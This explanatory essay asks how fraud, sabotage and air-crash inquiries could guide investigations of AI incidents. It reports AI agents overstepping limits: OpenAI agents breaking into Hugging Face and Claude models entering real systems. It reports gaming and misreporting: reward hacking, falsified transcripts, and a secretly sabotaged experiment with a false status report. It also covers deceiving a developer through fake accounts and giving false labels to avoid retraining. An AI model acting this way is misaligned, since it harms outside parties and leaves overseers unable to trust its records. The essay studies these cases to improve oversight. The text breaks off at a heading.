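# Insider-threat, fraud and sabotage investigation as models for investigating AI incidents caused by the system's own aims

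## What changes when the failing agent may have acted on purpose?

Accident investigators, who learned much of their method in aviation, reconstruct how a flight or an industrial process failed so that it will not fail the same way again. They generally assume that everyone involved wanted things to go well. Investigators of fraud, espionage and sabotage cannot assume this, because someone may have caused the harm on purpose, and that person may also have written or altered the records and may be among the people they interview.

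An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, over many steps. When an agent does harm that nobody asked for, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators have to decide which existing methods to borrow. They can examine the agent as they would a failed part, or they can allow that it may have had aims of its own and covered its tracks.

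In the second tradition, an insider is someone who does harm using access the organisation gave them. Fraud is deception for gain. Embezzlement is the theft of money or property by someone the owner trusted with it. Sabotage is deliberate damage to an organisation's work, equipment or systems, and can be as hard to notice as the deletion of some code. Insiders are hard to investigate because they had a legitimate reason to be there, so the traces of the crime look much like those of ordinary work.

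### How an accident inquiry works

The usual reference point is *Annex 13*, the international rules for investigating aircraft accidents. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted the first edition in 1951 and the thirteenth in 2024. Under these rules, the country where the aircraft came down opens the inquiry and guards the wreckage. An investigator-in-charge gets unrestricted access to all relevant material. The investigators read out the flight recorders without delay, visit the scene where they can, take witness statements and, after a fatal accident, have a pathologist examine the dead crew. At the end, they report any causes they could determine and recommend changes where appropriate.

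ICAO states that the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. Its purpose is not "to apportion blame or liability", and any proceedings that do so must run separately. ICAO defines causes as "actions, omissions, events, conditions, or a combination thereof", and naming a cause does not imply that anyone was at fault.

This restraint has a practical purpose. ICAO warns that if information given to investigators isn't protected, people may stop disclosing it openly, and safety would suffer. The investigating country therefore cannot release cockpit recordings or witness statements for other purposes unless a designated authority decides that the case for disclosure outweighs the likely damage to this and future investigations. This protection works very well when the witness is a mechanic who forgot a bolt and fears for his job.

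The bargain is much worse when the witness crashed the aircraft deliberately or helped someone who did. Such a crash still counts as an accident, because serious structural damage is enough, regardless of intent. But the rules contain little on how to investigate it. An investigator who suspects "an act of unlawful interference" must immediately make sure the aviation security authorities know, and specialists in deliberate harm then take over.

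This handover has not gone smoothly. In March 2026 ICAO amended the rules after accidents with suspected unlawful interference raised doubts about whether safety inquiries could proceed independently or finish at all. Some countries had ended their inquiries or transferred them entirely to other organisations, and the final safety report came late or never. From November 2028 there will be guidance on handling conflicts of interest, for instance by delegating the inquiry to another country or inviting outside observers. The amendment also makes clear that investigators must have unrestricted access to evidence. These are sensible changes to who investigates, but they do not provide a method for dealing with a witness who lies.

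### When someone may be hiding something

Once concealment is possible, records may be false, gaps in the evidence become ambiguous, testimony may be a lie, and the investigator has to find out what the agent intended. A simulation of an AI agent at work shows all four of these changes.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, describes tests that placed models in fictional workplaces to look for harmful behaviour. In one test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on an experiment it had objected to. It secretly disabled the experiment's active ingredient and let the experiment go ahead. The software logged a success, and the agent then wrote a status report describing a routine run. Accident investigators know to check recordings for damage, but this log was undamaged and still misleading, and the suspect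 had written the report that summarised the run.

Missing evidence is even harder to interpret. If a flight recorder stops early, investigators naturally guess that it lost power. In another run of the same scenario, the agent removed files it had used for the tampering. But agents also delete temporary files during normal work, and both kinds of deletion leave the same gap in the directory. The investigator can't rule out concealment, but she can't presume it either, since most missing files weren't removed to hide anything.

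The agent disclosed what it had done only after the fictional project lead asked about it directly. It said her questions had left it "no room to lie by omission". The protections from punishment that encourage honest witnesses to talk would not have helped here, because fear of punishment was not what had kept the agent silent.

When an AI agent causes an incident, investigators need to establish its intent even if their only goal is prevention. Aviation investigators can often do without intent, since a better checklist helps whether the pilot was tired or distracted. But Lynch and colleagues point out that a model that fails to notice a harm needs different safeguards from one that notices and goes ahead anyway. If an agent deleted a database because it misread an instruction, a clearer instruction may well fix the problem, but it won't help if the agent deleted the database to stop a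 project.

### Mistakes, zeal and own aims

Investigators of AI agents have an unusual amount to read. The transcript of an agent's run records its actions, their results and often its chain of thought, which is the reasoning text the model writes before it acts or answers. This text can be surprisingly frank. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought laid out a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping the tests of its code. This is reward hacking, which means getting a task marked as done by exploiting the marking instead of doing the task. But the chain of thought may not reflect what drives the model's behaviour, and the researchers who reported the OpenAI case found that heavy training pressure against such reasoning can lead models to hide the misbehaviour.

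With a harmful transcript in hand, an investigator has three main explanations to weigh.

- The agent made a mistake, meaning that it did not realise the act was harmful or unwanted.
- It pursued the assigned task overzealously, and crossed lines because crossing them got the task done.
- It acted on its own aims, which are goals that guide a system's behaviour and that nobody who built or instructed it intended.

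The distinction between error, zeal and an unintended aim is not always clear. In 2024 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris asked an agent to connect to a computer on his network and walked away. The agent made system changes he had not intended, which left the machine unusable. That could be error or zeal, and nothing in the episode suggests concealment. Reward hacking mostly looks like zeal, though one could argue that pursuing high scores is already an aim nobody intended.

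What the agent knew is a separate question. A misaligned act is a harmful act the system took knowing that it went against what its users or developers wanted. An overzealous agent can commit one as easily as an agent with its own aims. "Knowing" here describes how the system uses information and does not require a humanlike mind. The transcript may not be enough to establish what the agent knew, and investigators may then have to rerun the situation with changes.

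### An accident-style framework for AI agents

Ezell and colleagues' framework is a good example of what the accident tradition can offer. They model it on "human factors" methods, which trace an accident back along a chain of causes from the individual error to the organisation behind it. They distinguish three kinds of cause and list the records an investigator would need for each.

| Factor | What it covers | Records that bear on it most directly |
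|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools) | Standing instructions, scaffolding logs, system documentation, change logs |
| Contextual | How the task was set, the tools available, the information the agent met | User prompts, outside content the agent read, tool versions, permissions and errors |
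| Cognitive | Failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or execution | Reasoning text, responses and actions, timestamps and other log data |

Reasoning text, actions and log data also help with the other two factors. Investigators may need access to the exact model version and its settings, mainly to reconstruct the incident.

Ezell and colleagues apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant. Security researchers had shown that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The system factor was scaffolding that failed to filter the malicious input or catch the harmful output, and the contextual factor was the email. They suggest two possible cognitive factors. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a trusted request, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. They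 ask for the reasoning text to see how the model weighed the instructions.

The framework from Ezell and colleagues leaves some room for bad intent. They class manipulating a user into buying something as a cognitive failure, and they list training that reinforces the wrong goal, including power-seeking, among the system factors. They also warn that an agent's written reasoning does not always reflect the process behind its action. But their detailed list of causes covers misreading, forgetting, distraction and bad choices, and has no entry for concealment, such as falsifying a report.

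The gap matters most for the cognitive factor, where the evidence is largely what the agent wrote and did. If the agent was concealing something, the investigator is relying on a record the suspect produced. Timestamps and logs from other components can help if the agent could not alter them, but the framework has no test for whether it could. Its advice on record-keeping mostly concerns privacy and storage cost. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping full logs for a default initial period and extending it if an investigation becomes necessary, and they note that Anthropic's default at the time was 30 days. This works if somebody notices the harm before the logs are deleted, but if a deception went undetected for two months, a 30-day default would already have erased the logs of how it began.

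None of this makes the framework wrong. Most agent incidents may well be accidents, and investigators could easily add concealment to the list of causes. But if an agent conceals what it did, every other cause on the list becomes less certain, because the records used to identify it might be false.

### The case for treating AI as an insider

In June 2026, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, addressed a memorandum to the US government titled *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026). It calls the potential risk from AI models in sensitive posts "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by human insiders.

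An insider is a risk because he has authorised access and can use it to do damage. Pistillo and colleagues argue that AI models meet both conditions. Models now run on classified American military networks, and the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform has passed 1.3 million users. In research settings, models have leaked information, blackmailed people, sabotaged work and tried to copy themselves elsewhere. They have also lied about what they did and interfered with oversight, which would help them avoid detection. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want the government to test models adversarially, monitor them continuously and restrict what they can do, much as it vets and monitors its cleared staff.

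The argument by Pistillo and colleagues depends heavily on their definition of insider risk. They take it from official American guidance, under which an insider can do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", and carelessness counts. A clerk who mislays a file is therefore an insider risk, and so is an AI agent that does the same. This definition works for deciding what to secure, but it is less useful after an incident, when the investigator has to find out whether the harm was witting. Pistillo and colleagues also conclude that AI models themselves, and not just the risk they pose, have become indistinguishable from human personnel, which their two premises do not support.

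The comparison is older than the memorandum. Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment was subtitled "How LLMs could be insider threats". In that study, large language models in fictional scenarios resorted to blackmail and corporate espionage, in some cases to avoid a shutdown. The follow-up study by Lynch and colleagues, from summer 2026, separates harmful compliance, where a model goes along with a user's bad request, from cases where the model pursues its own motivation against instructions. Only the second kind resembles a disloyal insider, because a model that goes along with a bad request is closer to an employee who does whatever the boss asks.

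One objection to the comparison is about motive. Official guidance describes malicious insiders as people who seek personal benefit or act on a grievance, so investigators look at debts, resentments and stalled careers. An AI agent has no personal finances to examine. The Gemini agent did have something like a grievance, since the project lead had overruled its objections and restricted its posting rights, but the researchers had written that backstory.

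Other motives in the same study are stranger. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label whether another model had obeyed its operator, using transcripts in which it had refused on ethical grounds. When the instructions warned that the truthful label would help train such refusals out of future models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave the false label in 85.6% of calls. When the warning applied to the false label instead, the rate fell to 16.7%. The result suggests that investigators can study motive in AI systems by changing what is at stake and observing how the behaviour changes, but that the checklist used for human insiders is a poor guide to the motives they will find.

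The other objection is that misbehaviour in adversarial tests need not recur in deployment, as Pistillo and colleagues concede. In the sabotage scenario from Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. One other model hid an intervention once. The remaining ten hid nothing in 200 runs, although each openly overrode its operator at least twice. Ordinary incident analysis can cope with open defiance because it leaves an accurate record. The researchers had also searched for failures and refined the scenario against particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the rates don't show how often this happens in real work.

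Gemini also wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. It hid its sabotage in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, too few runs to tell whether the suspicion made a difference. Artificial tests can understate the danger as well as exaggerate it, because models may behave better when they recognise a test. When Anthropic researchers suppressed the internal signals of test awareness in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, its rate of blackmail in the original scenario rose from zero to about 7%.

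## Have AI systems yet done anything that calls for such an investigation?

AI systems have already done things that call for such an investigation, although nobody has yet caught one carrying out a hidden long-term plan outside a simulation. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI attacked another company, recognised that this was outside their assignment, and falsified parts of the record of their own actions. Accident investigators have few methods for dealing with that combination, even if the agents only wanted a passing score.

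*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest independent account of the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of AI agents, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, along with the messages the agents had sent one another.

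### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness. The agent has to use that weakness to break in and bring back a "flag", a piece of secret data that proves it succeeded. In an estimated 30–40% of the tasks, the weakness doesn't allow a break-in. The test's developers included these tasks unintentionally, because it is often hard to tell whether a weakness can be exploited.

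OpenAI began the experiments on July 7 and ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel, some for several days. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI describes as highly persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running without its usual cybersecurity filters. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but all of them fetched software from the same internal store, where they could see traces of one another's activity.

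OpenAI had an earlier warning. In late June agents had gained administrator access to the store and were leaving messages for each other in it. On July 4 their traffic caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, switched to a clean copy of the store on July 6 and approved a restart the next day. By late evening on July 8 a new batch of agents had set up message boards of their own.

The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible, and it asked for ideas in its first message. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

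Within an hour, an agent suggested a way to solve the original problem by calculating the flags without breaking into anything, and another later confirmed that it worked. But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI had not set up such a check, and the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and passed. Instead, they spent the following days trying to get past the check they expected. One group tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, and others tried to alter the logs or interfere with the grading. An agent with a large remaining budget became the main coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments.

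The agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for records of earlier ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked. On July 10 one of them found working login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to extract files from Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon another agent could run its own commands on them. Over 90% of the agents active on the board in this period joined in, and about 700 took part overall. By early July 12 they had reached private databases and code. Then a large share of the agents, including the leaders of the attack, stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

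### What the agents wanted and what they knew

To find out why the agents joined, Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to label the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could receive several labels.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or transcripts of other runs | 89 |
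| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive for around 60 of the 100 was to understand the scorer, and for roughly 30 it was to find solutions or transcripts. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels closely, so the exact numbers don't deserve much weight. The general picture is more reliable because it matches what the agents had been working on for two days before the attack. Many of the agents had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help and just hoped to find something interesting.

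The agents seem to have known that they were out of bounds, so these were misaligned acts rather than mistakes. In a smaller sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence that agents often recognised the behaviour as unintended, and they saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

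Some agents showed restraint, but it rarely changed much. One refused to take part. Another found that it could reboot or delete Hugging Face's servers and didn't do so, but kept using its stolen credentials. A third asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and an agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). The agent that vetoed it had found the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's files.

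No agent told a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so. One decided that reporting the exposed credentials was not its task, and others saw no obvious way to raise the alarm and did not look for one.

### What they tried to hide, and from whom

At least 20% of the agents in the dataset showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contain falsified entries, in which the recorded command did not produce the result shown. Every falsification Wijk and colleagues found was a small test and easy to spot. In one, a harmless word replaced another. Agents also tried to remove earlier entries showing that they had seen a flag too soon, apparently without success.

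Wherever agents gave a reason for altering transcripts, it was to deceive the automated scorer, not people. They also made no attempt to disguise their reasoning in their chains of thought, which anyone with the full transcript could read. An agent trying to deceive OpenAI's staff would have had good reason to keep its plan for a forgery out of that transcript.

Agents also frequently reasoned about getting past automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. Reasoning about evading people was rare and weak, and the clearest examples concerned Hugging Face. There, one agent submitted a malicious change to a private code repository and labelled it as temporary diagnostics. That label would have misled a human reviewer even if the agent was thinking only of the next technical obstacle.

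The finding that all the falsifications were small is also only weakly reassuring, because a more careful forgery would be harder to detect. The investigators' first search for deception missed the falsified entries, which they discovered on their third visit. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, did most of the reading, and Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that it misled them.

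A forged entry is a problem for investigators even if it wasn't meant to deceive them. If a bookkeeper invents a receipt only because the accounting software requires one, the auditor who arrives a month later still has to deal with a false receipt.

### Own aims, or reward hacking taken very far?

Most of the evidence on motive points to reward hacking. The agents couldn't pass their tasks honestly, so they tried to pass dishonestly, and the attack was a step towards that. They also abandoned steps that didn't help. The coordinator had hoped that Hugging Face's infrastructure might be connected to the programs it was supposed to break into. It sent other agents to look, and when they found no connection, it seems to have dropped the matter. An agent that wanted power for later use would hardly have given up access to a company's production servers.

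Reward hacking explains the cooperation much less well. An agent that is only trying to get its own task marked as passed has no reason to work on anyone else's, yet agents constantly shared discoveries that did nothing for their own scores. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own task to gather information for the others. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated to end its run for such an experiment, and others urged it on until it decided, "Sacrifice rational." The task instructions did not include helping other agents, and OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart. Helping the "collective", as the agents called it, therefore looks very much like a goal that nobody intended.

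One reply is that the volunteers sacrificed little, since they often believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway for having already seen the flag. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment also put its own task ahead of the collective. It set up the experiment on itself, then deleted it minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high.

The other reply is that OpenAI may have taught the agents to do this. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. This explanation may well be right, but it is not evidence against the agents having aims of their own. If training in teamwork produces agents that help each other break into a company, those agents still have a goal the developer didn't intend. AI systems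 will presumably acquire any aims of their own through training in some such way.

The available evidence can't settle the question. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and Wijk and colleagues could not query the main model. A reasonable reading is that the agents chose what to attack and falsify because they wanted to pass, and that a few attempts at cheating grew into an operation of 700 because of an unintended readiness to help other agents. Neither motive appears to have involved a plan that went beyond the test.

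The answer would affect the remedy. If this was only reward hacking, OpenAI could fix much of the problem by removing the impossible tasks and making the scoring harder to cheat. Those changes wouldn't remove a readiness to help other agents. Some agents on the board worked together on honest solutions, again without permission, which suggests that the cooperation didn't depend on the cheating.

### Other incidents

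METR was collecting cases of misbehaving agents before the July attack. Its *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, describes a catalogue that rates each incident on two scales. Overreach measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for instance by escaping a restricted environment or using resources it was not supposed to have. Deceptiveness measures what the agent did to avoid detection, such as lying to users, erasing evidence or choosing the approach least likely to get it caught. The incidents come from published reports, private reports by AI companies and cheating in METR's own tests.

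Rating overreach and deceptiveness on separate scales helps distinguish open defiance from concealment. The Hugging Face attack clearly belongs near the top of the overreach scale. Its deceptiveness is harder to rate, because the tampering was persistent but aimed at software.

METR concluded from these incidents and other evidence that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The Hugging Face attack fits that description, though it was far larger than most people would have expected from it. The catalogue can't show how common such behaviour is, since it contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported.

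In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, added a fourth. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. One of those systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task. A wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

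These cases show how much can go wrong when investigators accept a model's explanation of itself. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, it had rerun parts of the episode with changes and no longer held that view. Anthropic now says the model's reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. That puts the case somewhere between a mistake and a misaligned act, rather like that of an employee who avoids asking a question because he would prefer not to know the answer.

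The Hugging Face findings also rest largely on what agents wrote, but those agents admitted that they were out of scope, whereas Mythos 5 offered an excuse. Such an admission is usually better evidence than an excuse because the writer has less to gain from it.

Mythos 5 was also involved in an incident reported by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. AISI had asked the model to retrieve a flag from a simulated network and had deliberately left internet access on, which was then its standard practice. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software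 developer to approve malicious code. This deception is more worrying than most of what happened in July because it targeted a person whose job was to check the code.

### Developments since October 2026

Further disclosures have mostly added smaller incidents. In October Anthropic reported that its agents had tried to break into or interfere with American government websites. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes one case in which Mythos 5, trying to work out where a photograph was taken, found access tokens for a government map and queried the map's server directly. In another, the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been told to carry out example tasks on random web pages, came across a police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip falsely claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. The police system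 flagged the tip as spam. Filling in the page's form was consistent with the model's instructions, and nothing suggests that it was hiding anything or wanted to disrupt the case. A false statement by itself is therefore poor evidence of a motive.

Newer models appear to overstep less. Anthropic tested its models in deliberately weakened sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used off-limits credentials or files in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often than earlier Claude models did. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness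 of being tested explains the improvement.

A separate Anthropic test offers a small clue about the cause. Anthropic gave models routine tasks and left useful resources just outside the permitted area. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that stating the rules explicitly reduced attempts to get past them, so at least some of the overreach came from agents that were unsure where the boundary was or treated silence as permission. This doesn't explain what the Hugging Face agents did, because their instructions made clear that they could use only the specified weakness.

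In late November several developers accused Claude of secretly spoiling their work, which is much closer to insider sabotage. The evidence so far is weak. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) recounts the most detailed accusation, from Jake Kozloski, the head of the dating company Keeper. According to the timeline he published, drawn from work logs and messages, Claude agreed to keep members' stated preferences about skin tone, but its helper agents then removed them. Claude reported the change as a bug fix and later drafted a message saying that every preference was included, according to the same timeline. Anthropic denies that Claude secretly sabotages code.

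If the timeline is accurate, Keeper received false reports about its own software, which is serious whatever the cause. That does not show that Claude intended to deceive anyone. One helper agent may have applied an overcautious rule, and the agent writing the summaries may have left it out. The rule also discarded preferences about freckles, which looks more like clumsy code than ideology. Kozloski had also asked a rival model, Google's Gemini 4 Neon, to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code, and an auditor given that question is rather likely to find sabotage.

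In September Anthropic announced that METR would investigate the four cybersecurity incidents involving its agents, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR does not appear to have published any findings by late November, so for now the claim that Claude concealed nothing in those incidents comes from Anthropic alone. METR did publish a report on Anthropic on November 5, but it covers how far AI is speeding up the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is separate from the hacking investigation.

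## How do air-crash investigators conclude that a pilot acted deliberately?

Investigators reach this conclusion mostly by elimination. They work out whether any fault could have caused the crash without the pilot's involvement, check the pilot's apparent actions against data from instruments the pilot did not control, and look for signs of preparation. They treat motive as a separate question and sometimes leave it open.

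Investigators rely heavily on the cockpit voice recorder, which stores sound, and the flight data recorder, which stores measurements such as altitude, speed and the positions of the control surfaces. Both recorders ran long enough to be useful on EgyptAir 990 in 1999 and Germanwings 9525 in 2015. On SilkAir 185 in 1997, both stopped before the dive, and the investigators never agreed on a cause.

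Pilots rarely crash aircraft deliberately. *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the report on the Germanwings crash by the French air accident bureau (BEA), lists 12 earlier events since 1980, excluding terrorism, in which a crew member had deliberately endangered the aircraft, might have done so, or had a mental disorder that affected safety. Five of the 12 killed nobody. An investigator who suspects that a pilot acted deliberately therefore has to address the more common explanations first.

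### EgyptAir 990

On 31 October 1999 a Boeing 767 crashed into the Atlantic about half an hour after leaving New York, killing all 217 people on board. Because it crashed in international waters, Egypt was responsible for the investigation as the country where the plane was registered. Egypt asked the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to run it. The NTSB's *EgyptAir Flight 990* (2002) gives an almost second-by-second timeline of the last minutes.

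The long flight carried two crews. The relief first officer took the right-hand seat little more than 20 minutes after takeoff, although relief crews usually waited three or four hours. At 1:48 a.m. the captain went to the toilet. The relief first officer said quietly, "I rely on God." About a minute later the autopilot disconnected, and eight seconds after that the throttles moved back to idle and the nose dropped. The captain came back within 15 seconds, asking what was happening. Someone then cut off the fuel to both engines, and the relief first officer replied "It's shut" when the captain asked about it.

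A person appears to have carried out some of these actions. The throttle levers moved at 25 degrees per second, faster than the automatic throttle's maximum of 10.5. No alarm sounded when the autopilot disconnected, though a failure would have triggered one.

Movement of the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up or down, caused the dive. The NTSB reviewed a long list of failures that might have moved them and dismissed most because their effects looked nothing like the recorded data. The remaining four each required two things to go wrong together. Engineers reproduced all four on the ground in a 767 fitted with instruments and calculated what each would have done at the start of the dive.

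| Failure on the right-hand side | Right elevator, nose-down | Left elevator, nose-down |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the three hydraulic actuators disconnected | about 6° | no change |
| Two actuators jammed | about 6° | about 4° |
| One actuator jammed, another disconnected | about 6° | about 2.1° |
| Control cable jammed and broken | 1.4–5.0° | 1.2–3.9° |
| *Recorded on flight 990* | *about 3.8°* | *about 3.4°* |

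None of the three actuator failures fits, because each would have driven the right elevator well past its recorded position and held it there. The cable failure is harder to exclude this way, because the recorded positions fall within the range it could produce, so it matters more whether the pilots could have recovered. In the ground tests, either pilot could still move both elevators, and a pull of 50 to 100 pounds would have reversed the dive or slowed it significantly. Pilots from the NTSB, Boeing, EgyptAir and the American aviation regulator tried the three actuator failures in a simulator and could pull out of the dive using either control column, even after waiting 20 seconds. On flight 990, the elevators did not begin to move back up until about 20 seconds into the dive, after the captain had returned.

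Shortly after that, the left elevator went nose-up and the right nose-down, and they stayed split until the recording ended, while the captain repeatedly said, "Pull with me." The captain's column connects to the left elevator and the first officer's to the right, and a mechanism lets the two sides move separately if one jams.

The NTSB checked the data recorder's elevator readings by running the flight in a simulator. The elevator movements needed to reproduce the aircraft's motion closely matched the recorded ones. False readings should have disagreed with the motion. The recorders lost power once the engines stopped, and the aircraft flew on for nearly two minutes. The NTSB used ground radar to reconstruct that part of the flight, and found that the aircraft had fallen to about 16,000 feet, climbed to about 25,000 and then dived again. These altitudes are rough, but nobody in the cockpit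 could have altered them, because the radar measures radio waves bounced off the aircraft.

The relief first officer's words are much weaker evidence than his actions. He repeated the phrase 11 times, and investigators first took it to mean that he was placing his fate in God's hands. They later amended the translation, and EgyptAir explained that Egyptians often use the phrase to ask for help with everyday tasks. The NTSB also measured the pitch of his voice, which rose by no more than 25% during the emergency, while the captain's rose by as much as 65%. That suggests he was calm, but people react to danger differently. His pitch would be a poor basis for an accusation if the elevator data had pointed to another cause.

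Egypt rejected the American account. According to the aviation journalist David Learmount, Egyptian investigators wrote a 200-page analysis in which they favoured a double actuator failure as the explanation. EgyptAir pointed to a recovered actuator with a broken pin and a displaced spring. The NTSB found that the gap around the spring was about four times the thickness of the spring's wire, and concluded that the displaced coil could not have caused a jam.

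EgyptAir had a better objection to the simulations, which used real aerodynamic data only up to 91% of the speed of sound, while the aircraft reached about 99%. This casts some doubt on the interpretation of the elevator split, which occurred near the top speed, but it doesn't help explain the start of the dive, when the aircraft was still at normal cruising speed.

The airline also argued that the relief first officer had no motive, and that a man who wanted to crash would have locked the door and kept the engines at full power. But it is very hard to say what such a man would do. The NTSB attributed the crash to "the relief first officer's flight control inputs" and said it had not determined the reason for them. Although the finding does not use the word suicide, the Egyptians rejected it. Learmount observed that they agreed with the Americans only about the path the aircraft had flown.

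### SilkAir 185

On 19 December 1997 a SilkAir Boeing 737 left its cruising altitude of 35,000 feet and crashed into the Musi River in Indonesia, killing all 104 people on board. Flight Safety Foundation (2001) notes that both recorders stopped before the descent began and that the crew never declared an emergency. The voice recorder stopped first, roughly eight minutes before the crash.

EgyptAir's recorders also stopped in flight, but only after capturing the engine shutdown that cut their power. SilkAir's recorders captured nothing that explained why they stopped. Someone might have disconnected them, or there might have been an electrical fault.

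Indonesia's investigators did not decide whether the pilot acted deliberately. According to Aviation Safety Network, they could not explain why the aircraft left cruise flight or why its recorders stopped, and they concluded that the technical investigation had found no evidence of the cause. FlightGlobal reports that they attributed this to the highly fragmented wreckage and a near-total lack of useful data.

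The NTSB, which took part because the aircraft was American-made, objected in a letter of December 2000. Aviation Safety Network quotes its reasoning. The NTSB had found no mechanical fault that contributed to the crash, and it thought the flight path was consistent with someone holding the nose down. It said the crew could have recovered but did not try. It also said the evidence suggested that someone had disconnected the voice recorder on purpose, and that the captain was more likely than the first officer to have made the control inputs. CBS News reported that when asked about this, Oetarjo Diran, the head of the Indonesian inquiry, told reporters, "I cannot prove that assumption".

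The case against the captain is clearly weaker than the one against EgyptAir's relief first officer. No recording shows that either control column moved. The captain had once pulled the voice recorder's circuit breaker to preserve a conversation, so he knew how to stop it, but this is only weak evidence that he did so on this flight.

Singapore's police investigated the crew instead of the aircraft, and found no evidence of suicidal tendencies or a motive in any crew member, according to a High Court judgment on eLitigation, the Singapore courts' online service. Yet the captain had disciplinary problems at the airline and financial troubles, according to Singapore's National Library Board (2009). Neither finding is strong evidence about whether the crash was deliberate, because many pilots have debts and never harm anyone, and the NTSB identified no motive for EgyptAir 990 either.

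The families of some victims sued in the United States, and in 2004 a Los Angeles jury decided that a defective valve in the rudder control system had caused the crash. It ordered the manufacturer, Parker Hannifin, to pay damages. The jury did not review the NTSB's reasoning, because American law bars the use of the agency's accident reports in civil suits for damages.

The NTSB's explanation is probably the better one because it accounts for both the dive and the stopped recorders. A faulty rudder valve would not have stopped a voice recorder minutes before anything else went wrong. But the NTSB's explanation depends on assuming that the dive and the stopped recorders are connected, and Indonesia could reasonably think that this fell short of proof.

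### Germanwings 9525

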